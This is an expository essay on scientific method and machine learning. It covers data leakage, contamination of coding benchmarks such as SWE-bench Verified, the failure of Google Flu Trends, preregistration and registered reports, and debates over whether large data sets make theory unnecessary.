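Leakage can also make a held-out test fail, even the first time it is used. It occurs when the data contain a relationship between the predictors and the outcome that comes from how the data were collected or processed, and that won't exist where the model is meant to be used. The adjusted counts in the cancer microbiome study contained such a relationship.

Held-out tests most often go wrong because information from the test set leaks into training. Suppose a researcher has 100 patients and 10,000 genes, none of which affects the disease. The researcher picks the 20 genes most strongly correlated with the disease in all 100 patients, then splits the patients in half. A simple vote of those 20 genes will classify more than 90% of the held-out patients correctly, although its accuracy on new patients would be 50%. The researcher fitted the final model only to the training half,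 but had already used the test half to choose the genes.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, divide leakage into eight types in three groups.

- The training and test sets aren't properly separate. There may be no test set at all, the same case may appear in both, or the researcher may have filled in missing values or chosen variables using all the data.
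- The model uses a variable it shouldn't have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether people took drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test set differs from the cases the claim is about. For example, a study of tumour images put different images of the same patients in both sets, though its claim concerned new patients. Another study, on autism, left out the borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. A model that forecasts the future can also leak if some of its training data are more recent than its test data.

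Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, their updated list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2024), covered 648 papers across 30 fields. One review of studies that predict court decisions found problems in 156 of 171. These numbers can't be used to estimate how common leakage is in science as a whole, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. The counts are probably too low, though, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

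Kapoor and Narayanan examined one subject, the prediction of civil wars, in detail. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a simple method that is decades old. All of these papers had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and in another they had used variables that stood in for the outcome. Once the errors were corrected, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone.

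Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to answer 21 questions about why their results don't depend on leakage. *REFORMS*, a checklist from 19 researchers in several fields, also covers other errors. A checklist can remind people to split the data before processing them, but recognizing some kinds of leakage requires knowledge of the subject. For example, a model that predicts high blood pressure shouldn't use blood-pressure drugs as an input if patients take them because of the diagnosis, and a program can't detect that connection.

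### Benchmarks with public answers

Companies that build AI models compare them on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions. Large language models train on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and their answers, a problem called contamination. It is more serious than the reuse of ImageNet because a contaminated model has trained on the answers, whereas the people who tuned models on ImageNet learned only the models' scores.

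SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI models' programming ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes its 500 tasks. In each, a model must fix a real problem in one of 12 public software projects, and automatic tests check the repair. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed".

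OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as the first of two reasons. OpenAI used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or the original programmers' repairs, in places word for word. Another OpenAI model had solved 31 tasks that the company's engineers considered almost impossible. One of these required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software.

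The other reason is faulty marking. Engineers checked 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the automatic tests rejected correct repairs, for instance because a function didn't have the name the original programmer chose. Even if the 362 unchecked tasks were all sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a model that passed every sound task and failed every faulty one would have scored only about three points more.

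OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it has an interest in how people judge the scores. But its evidence also counts against its own models, and anyone can check it by comparing the models' answers with the public code. The evidence doesn't show how many points contamination added to any model's score.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail. The trail would cover leakage checks, any requirements that the tests assume but the tasks don't state, and a separate score on a cleaner subset of tasks. Keeping tasks private reduces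 contamination but prevents outsiders from checking them for errors.

### Google Flu Trends

A model can pass a clean held-out test and still fail in use. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figures about two weeks late, and Google hoped to provide its estimates almost immediately.

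Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points. They ranked the terms by how well each matched the official figures and used cross-validation to decide how many to include. According to a draft of *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, the best results came from the top 45. Performance fell sharply when they added the 81st term, "oscar nominations". "High school basketball" was also in the top 100.

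Some search terms have nothing to do with flu but are popular in winter. Cross-validation does little to catch this kind of coincidence because the held-out weeks came from the same flu seasons or similar ones, so a term that follows the calendar matches the flu in those weeks too. The engineers of Google Flu Trends left out some obviously irrelevant terms, but the tracker still partly measured winter. When a new strain of flu spread outside the usual season in 2009, Flu Trends missed it completely.

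Google revised the model that year, but it later failed in the other direction. From August 2011 to September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point in the 2012–2013 season they were more than double the official figure. Changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause than alarming news reports, which may have led healthy people to search for flu but can't easily explain two years of errors. In 2011 the search engine began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as fever. Both changes could have increased searches about flu without any increase in flu. Held-out data from before the changes could not have revealed this problem.

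Comparing Flu Trends with a simple forecast based on old CDC figures would have exposed the problem sooner. In the later period, that forecast had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends. A forecast that combined the two had an error of 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information. Yang, Santillana and Kou later built a tracker on this principle, which they describe in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, who were prominent critics of Flu Trends, wrote in *Twitter: Big Data Opportunities* (2014) that its problems are not inherent to the field of big data.

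### Four kinds of fresh data

"Fresh data" can mean anything from a random tenth of the same dataset to a new experiment. The table lists four kinds, roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

| Fresh data | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of the same data | Overfitting and chance patterns | Faults in the whole data set |
| Later period | Patterns that fade as conditions change | Lasting peculiarities of one place or instrument |
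| Another site | Peculiarities of one hospital, laboratory or population | Misleading associations that exist everywhere |
| New experiment | Associations that don't reflect cause and effect | Differences between the experiment and ordinary life |

A random split tests a model on cases from the same source as its training data, which is enough for some uses. A factory that sorts bolts with one camera, for example, only needs a model that works on new images from that camera. Most scientific claims are broader. Kapoor and Narayanan cite programs that learned to detect pneumonia in images from one hospital and did worse on images from another, because the hospitals produced their images slightly differently. Testing on a random split of the first hospital's images would not have revealed this drop in performance.

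Which of the middle two kinds is the harder test depends on the problem. Search habits change quickly, so a later period was the harder test for Flu Trends, but for a medical image program, a second hospital may be harder than another year at the first. Physicists who collect new collisions and geneticists who test their variants in new samples also learn more if the new detector or population doesn't share the faults of the old one.

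The link between vitamin D and depression shows why a new experiment comes last in the table. If the link is due to poor diet, it will still appear in a random half of the survey, in next year's survey and probably in another country's. In all three, a model could use the link to predict who is depressed. But finding out whether vitamin D pills would help requires giving them to some people at random and comparing those people with the rest.

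## Starting from a model

A test on fresh data can show that a pattern lasts, but not why it exists. In model-first analysis, the researcher starts with an explanation and works out what it predicts before looking at the data. This method has five steps.

1. State the mechanism that is supposed to produce the data.
2. Derive what the mechanism predicts and, above all, what it forbids.
3. Simulate data from the mechanism and from rival explanations, to check that the planned analysis can tell them apart.
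4. Fix the analysis, including the results that would count as failure.
5. Look at the data.

### Testing the nitrogen theory

The gardener thinks fertiliser helps tomatoes because the soil is short of nitrogen. If so, nitrogen alone should add about 8 cm, as the whole fertiliser did, and a fertiliser with everything except nitrogen should add nothing.

The gardener plans three groups of eight plants. One group gets nothing, one gets nitrogen dissolved in water, and one gets the nitrogen-free fertiliser in the same amount of water. The theory passes if the nitrogen group averages at least 4 cm more than the untreated plants and the nitrogen-free group averages less than 4 cm more.

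Before planting, the gardener simulates the experiment under four assumptions about what the plants lack. In each simulation, supplying whatever is missing adds 8 cm to a plant's height, and heights otherwise have a standard deviation of 4 cm. The table compares the planned test with the usual one, in which the gardener checks only whether eight plants given the whole fertiliser in water are significantly taller than eight untreated ones.

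| What the plants lack | Chance of passing "fertilised plants are taller" | Chance of passing the nitrogen test |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 99% | 95% |
| Phosphorus | 99% | almost zero |
| Water | 99% | 2% |
| Nothing | 5% | 2% |

With four plants per group, a correct theory would pass the nitrogen test only 84% of the time, so the gardener keeps eight per group. The gardener then writes down when to measure the plants and what to do about any that die.

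Suppose the nitrogen group is 7 cm taller than the untreated plants and the nitrogen-free group is 5 cm taller. The theory fails, because if it were right, the nitrogen-free group would be at least 5 cm taller than the untreated plants in only about one in 160 experiments. The untreated plants may have been thirsty or short of several nutrients, and a new experiment with equal watering could help decide between these explanations. By the usual test, the same results would probably have counted as a success for the nitrogen theory.

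Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have shown a claim to be false, had the claim been false. The nitrogen test is severe against all three rivals, while the usual test is severe only against the last. The nitrogen theory rules out most possible results, as do the numerical predictions that Meehl admired in physics.

But a test is severe only against rival explanations that its design can expose. If the gardener had given the nitrogen in water and the nitrogen-free fertiliser as a dry powder, plants that lacked water rather than nitrogen would still have passed the test 95% of the time. Planning can't prevent this error unless someone thinks of thirst as a possible explanation.

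### Drawing the causes

A causal diagram makes the first two steps more precise. The researcher draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others worked out rules for what such a diagram predicts. The nitrogen theory gives this diagram:

fertiliser → nitrogen in the leaves → height

If the diagram is complete, then among plants with equal leaf nitrogen, the fertilised ones should be no taller than the rest. The diagram also shows why it is a mistake, and a common one, to adjust for leaf nitrogen as just one more variable in the table. An analyst who does so will conclude that fertiliser does nothing, because the adjustment removes the only route by which fertiliser affects height.

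In the vitamin D example, by contrast, poor diet has arrows to both low vitamin D and depression, so the analyst should adjust for diet. The columns of data alone can't distinguish the two situations, because the diagrams A → B → C, A ← B → C and A ← B ← C all predict the same correlations. The researcher has to choose between them using experiments, the order of events or knowledge of the subject.

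### Hiding the answer

Physicists often use blind analysis, in which they hide the result from themselves until they have fixed the method. An experiment at Fermilab measured how fast particles called muons wobble in a magnetic field. Two physicists outside the team set the experiment's clock to a secret frequency, so the team could not tell whether its result agreed with the Standard Model. After the team finished checking its analysis, it opened an envelope containing the frequency in February 2021.

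Blinding can also test a whole team. In September 2010 a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations, which search for gravitational waves, secretly added a fake signal to the data. Their colleagues found it, analysed it for months and wrote a paper before learning that it was fake.

An advantage of blind analysis over a written plan is that the analyst can still respond to surprises, such as a faulty detector, without knowing which response would favour the hoped-for result. But somebody has to keep the result hidden from the analyst, which is impossible with a health survey that anyone can download.

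### Preregistration and registered reports

Where researchers can't hide the data, they can preregister the study by publishing their plan before collecting any data. In a registered report, they also send the plan to a journal. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that reviewers judge the question and methods before any data exist. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. They may add other analyses afterwards. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

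Psychologists have used registered reports to check how many of their hypotheses succeed when nobody can select the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Anne Scheel and colleagues, compared the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports with the first in 152 ordinary papers. The data supported 44% of the hypotheses in the registered reports and 96% of those in the ordinary papers.

Other comparisons found smaller differences. The table also includes the psychology studies summarised in *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026), Wiseman and Watt's own study of research on psychic powers, and *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2,006 sports science papers.

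| Studies compared with ordinary ones | Hypotheses supported, planned studies | Hypotheses supported, ordinary studies |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, both kinds of plan (first comparison) | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology, both kinds of plan (second comparison) | 48% | 66% |
| Psychology, preregistration only | about 68% | about 68% |
| Parapsychology, preregistration with close review | 16% | 47% |
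| Sports science, preregistration only | 45% | 57% |

Differences in the hypotheses tested may explain part of the gap, which is the usual objection. Researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt a finding, and more than half of the 71 reports were attempts to replicate earlier work. But these differences can't explain the whole gap, because only about half of the reports that tested new hypotheses supported them.

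The 96% figure is also hard to believe on its own, because studies with 80% power would support only 80% of their hypotheses even if every one were true. If both groups had tested equally promising hypotheses equally well, positive results would have to be about 30 times as likely as negative ones to be published for selective publication alone to produce that figure. Such selection would be extreme, so differences in the hypotheses and flexible analysis probably both contributed.

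The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* describes a study that compared 29 registered reports with 57 other papers. Half of those papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, which partly avoids the objection. The registered reports were associated with higher quality. The Center promotes the format, so it isn't a neutral source.

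Parapsychology offers another way around this problem. If nobody has psychic powers, all of parapsychology's hypotheses here are false, and about 5% should succeed by chance. In ordinary parapsychology papers, 95 of 204 hypotheses succeeded, compared with 16 of 100 that researchers had preregistered in a registry at Edinburgh University.

A rate of 16% is still three times too high. Thirteen registered studies had not reported results or had stopped early, and if they had all reported failures, the rate would be about 12%. Faulty experiments could explain the remaining excess. Wiseman and Watt, the latter of whom helped to found the registry, warn that registered studies may differ from unregistered ones in quality or power.

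### When researchers ignore their plans

The registry's administrators asked for changes to almost every plan, while ordinary registries mostly accept whatever researchers send. Wiseman and Watt think this difference could explain why preregistration alone made no difference in one psychology study.

The sports science results support them. Of 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis, 93 had registered either a different hypothesis or none. Bennett and colleagues preregistered their own study, including a prediction that 15% to 25% of papers would be preregistered. They found that 10% were, and reported that their prediction had failed.

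The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy reexamining registered reports* describes a study in which papers matched, on average, only 60% of what their researchers had registered. Peter Clayson, who worked on the study, suspects that busy researchers are leaving out small changes rather than cheating. In medicine, about a third of registered trials report a different main outcome from the one in the plan.

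Preregistration also doesn't supply a theory. A researcher can preregister the claim that Baptists and Lutherans differ in how much they enjoy dancing, follow the plan perfectly, and confirm only that two variables are correlated, as most social variables are to some degree. With public data, nobody can prove that the researcher wrote the plan before looking at the data.

### Exploring and confirming

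The statistician John Tukey divided data analysis into exploration, which he compared to detective work, and confirmation, which he compared to a trial. A detective can follow any lead without a standard of proof, but a court needs one and can't rely on whatever first made the detective suspicious. Tukey thought science needed both kinds of analysis, and complained that statisticians taught only confirmation.

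In his 2019 article *Statistical Inference Enables Bad Science; Statistical Thinking Enables Good Science*, Christopher Tong went further, arguing that most research is exploratory because scientists use the data to decide how to analyse them. Nobody can then calculate the uncertainty properly, since the calculation assumes a model chosen beforehand. He concludes that most papers should drop p-values and confidence intervals and describe the data carefully, and that researchers should establish the claim later with new data from new settings. He would keep formal inference for studies with a fixed plan.

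In *Don’t divorce statistical inference from “statistical thinking”*, part of an exchange with Tong, Mayo (2024) rejects the division between bad inference and good thinking. One strong argument for this view is that Tong needs formal inference to explain why a search of 1,000 variables misleads people, because the explanation depends on how often such a search finds patterns in noise. If papers stopped reporting error rates, readers would find it harder to notice that a researcher had ignored them.

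Genome-wide studies are exploratory in that nobody predicts which variants matter, but their p-values are valid because geneticists fix the tests and the threshold beforehand. Tong's argument therefore applies to analyses that change in response to the data, whether or not the researcher began with a theory.

### The end of theory

Some people doubt that science needs to start from theory. Anderson (2008), in *The End of Theory*, argued that huge data sets were making the cycle of hypothesis, model and test obsolete. His example was Google, which ranked web pages by counting links, without knowing why one page was better than another, and translated languages without understanding them. He thought science should learn from Google's approach, writing, "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves."

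His best scientific example was Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and found thousands of unknown species. Venter could say almost nothing about them except that their DNA was unlike any other on record. But a biologist needs a theory of how organisms inherit DNA to conclude that an unfamiliar sequence belongs to a new species. A computer without that theory could detect only that the string of letters was unfamiliar.

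Anderson quoted Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, as saying that all models are wrong and "increasingly you can succeed without them". In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig replied, "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it." He had told *Wired*'s fact-checkers he meant that a computer can often learn a model from data faster than a person can derive one. He adds that Anderson later told him, "I was going for a reaction."

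Norvig's own view is more useful than the invented quotation. If a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000, someone who predicts that it will land heads about half the time next week is assuming that the coin won't change and that the price of gold doesn't affect it. Even a spelling corrector that learns from data relies on the assumption that people make small errors more often than large ones. Norvig doesn't expect to find an equation as simple as Newton's for human behaviour, and he recommends using as much data as possible to fit complicated models.

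### Four objections to Anderson

Succi and Coveney gave four reasons why more data may not help. One is that averages become reliable slowly, or never, when extreme values are common. They imagined that human heights followed a Lorentz distribution, with a typical spread of 10 cm around 1.75 m. About 3% of people would then be taller than 2.75 m, and about half of those taller than 3.75 m. Averaging more heights would not help, because the average of a million would be as unreliable as a single height.

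This is a real danger in finance, but it depends on which summary statistic the analyst uses. The median of the same heights does become more accurate at the usual rate. The analyst needs a modest amount of theory about the data to know to choose the median.

Their second reason is that in some systems, small errors in the data lead a learning program to the wrong parameters. They concede that many different settings often work about equally well, and suspect that this explains machine learning's successes. Their third reason, that correlations in large data sets are mostly false, rests on the proof by Calude and Longo. Their fourth is that too much data can destroy information. They compare this to a population that stops growing when it runs out of food, but the analogy isn't evidence about data.

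Calude and Longo have a better argument against predicting by analogy with the past. The mathematician Mark Kac proved that the average time a system takes to return to a state is one divided by that state's probability. If ten independent variables each spend a tenth of their time near their present values, all ten will be near those values together only once in ten billion steps, on average. The wait grows exponentially with the number of variables, so even an enormous archive may contain no close match to today.

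In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures after learning from 39 years of records, even though weather forecasting seems to face this same problem. GraphCast applies the same calculation at every point on the globe rather than looking for an earlier day like today. The assumption is that air follows the same rules everywhere, so each day supplies many examples. The records also came from a physical model that filled the gaps between observations.

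Coveney and Highfield (2020), in *When We Can Trust Computers (and When We Can't)*, say that computer models deserve the most trust in fields with simple systems and strong theories, such as physics. They consider blind searching most dangerous in biology and medicine. That is probably right, but their advice to start from theory is hardest to follow in biology and medicine, the fields that need it most, because theory there is weaker.

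### Proteins and planets

Smith claims that reliable prediction requires a causal structure behind the data, though the person using the data may not know what that structure is. Protein structure is a good test of this claim. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and biologists spent decades trying to predict the shape from the chain. Their theory was that the chain settles into the shape with the lowest energy, but the calculation was usually too difficult. In 2020 the neural network AlphaFold 2, trained on about 170,000 known structures, came close to laboratory accuracy for most proteins in a contest whose organisers kept the answers secret.

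AlphaFold 2 is strong evidence that a program can predict without a person first working out the mechanism. It still fits Smith's weaker claim, because the pattern it uses has a cause. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes too, so the network can find positions that change together across related proteins. The designers also built in some geometry, such as how the distances between three points constrain one another.

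Accurate prediction doesn't show that a network has learned the physics. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and similar programs, which predict where a small molecule attaches to a protein. They replaced the amino acids that should hold the molecule in place with ones that could not. The programs often put it in the same position anyway, apparently because they had memorized where such molecules usually go.

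Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner version of this test on planets, where we know the right theory. They trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' next positions extremely well. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for the equation that best described its predictions. The equation was nonsense, and a different sample of solar systems gave a different one.

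The network may not have needed to learn forces, since Kepler predicted the planets' positions with ellipses decades before Newton. Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026) showed that what the network learns depends heavily on its design. They made it treat positions as continuous quantities and trained it to tolerate small errors, and it learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newton's forces instead.

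Both versions predict orbits, but only Newton's law also applies to apples and spacecraft. Restricting the network to recent positions built in a small but important piece of physics, the assumption that the future depends on the present state and not on the whole history, but it gave the network no information about gravity. So a network can find a law without being given it, though someone may have to guide it towards the right kind of law.

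### Building laws into the program

Scientists can also put known laws into a learning program deliberately. Karpatne, Atluri and colleagues (2016), in *Theory-guided Data Science*, describe five ways to do it:

- choose a type of model that can express only physically possible relationships
- steer the training towards such relationships, for instance with a penalty for breaking a law
- correct the program's output afterwards
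- combine a physical model of one part of the problem with a learned model of another
- use data to improve the physical model itself

For example, in a program that predicts lake temperature at different depths, the penalty can apply whenever the predictions place denser water above lighter water.

Karpatne and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of bias and variance. Ruling out impossible models leaves fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data, so variance falls. Bias should hardly change, because the true relationship is still among the models that remain. They think this matters more in science than at Google, where a translation program can learn from billions of examples, because scientists often have many variables and few representative cases.

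Their argument assumes the law is right. The earlier example of tomatoes given eight doses of fertiliser shows what happens if it isn't. The true curve is quadratic, but suppose a theory predicts a straight line. The table compares the squared errors on new plants for the straight line, the correct quadratic and a degree-7 polynomial, which can fit any values at the eight doses and so represents having no theory.

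| Plants | Right theory | Wrong theory | No theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22 | 25.3 | 32 |
| 16 | 19 | 23.3 | 24 |
| 80 | 16.6 | 21.7 | 17.6 |
| 800 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 16.2 |

With few plants, even the wrong theory predicts better than none, because it is roughly right and prevents overfitting. With many plants, the wrong theory predicts worst because extra data can't remove its bias, while having no theory barely reduces accuracy. Theory is therefore most valuable for prediction when data are scarce, which is close to what Anderson said.

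The comparison covers only new plants at the same doses. The unrestricted curve would be useless for a plant that gets 20 grams, no matter how many plants it was fitted to.

### When a wrong theory does more harm than none

A wrong theory does the most harm when people act on it without testing it. In the 1980s doctors knew that people with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. They reasoned that drugs that suppress the extra beats should save lives, and prescribed them widely. Two of these drugs did suppress the beats, but a large randomised trial found in 1989 that 7.7% of patients taking them had died, compared with 3.0% of those on a placebo.

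This reasoning looked as good as the reasoning behind aspirin, Smith's example of a successful theory. In both cases, only the trial showed whether the theory was right. A plausible theory can also lead researchers to skip the test, stop looking elsewhere, or accept weak evidence, as happened with candidate genes.

### Theories from AI

AI systems can now propose explanations, derive their consequences and write the simulations, so the first three steps of a model-first analysis take much less work. In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had reached the same answer after years of work but had not yet published it.

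The researchers had given the system one of their earlier papers, which contained part of the answer. This problem is hard to avoid with a system trained on most of the scientific literature. Its theory may fit known results because the system built the theory around them, in which case the fit is accommodation rather than prediction. A fair test requires data that did not exist or had not been released when the system was trained.

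Searching through many theories creates the same problem as searching through many variables. If an AI system proposes a thousand explanations for one data set, many will fit, much as hundreds of models fitted the 750 GeV excess. It helps most to have a theory that rules out a result its rivals allow, and an experiment that can check for that result. AI can suggest both within minutes, but the experiment itself can take much longer, such as the six weeks the gardener has to wait for the tomatoes.
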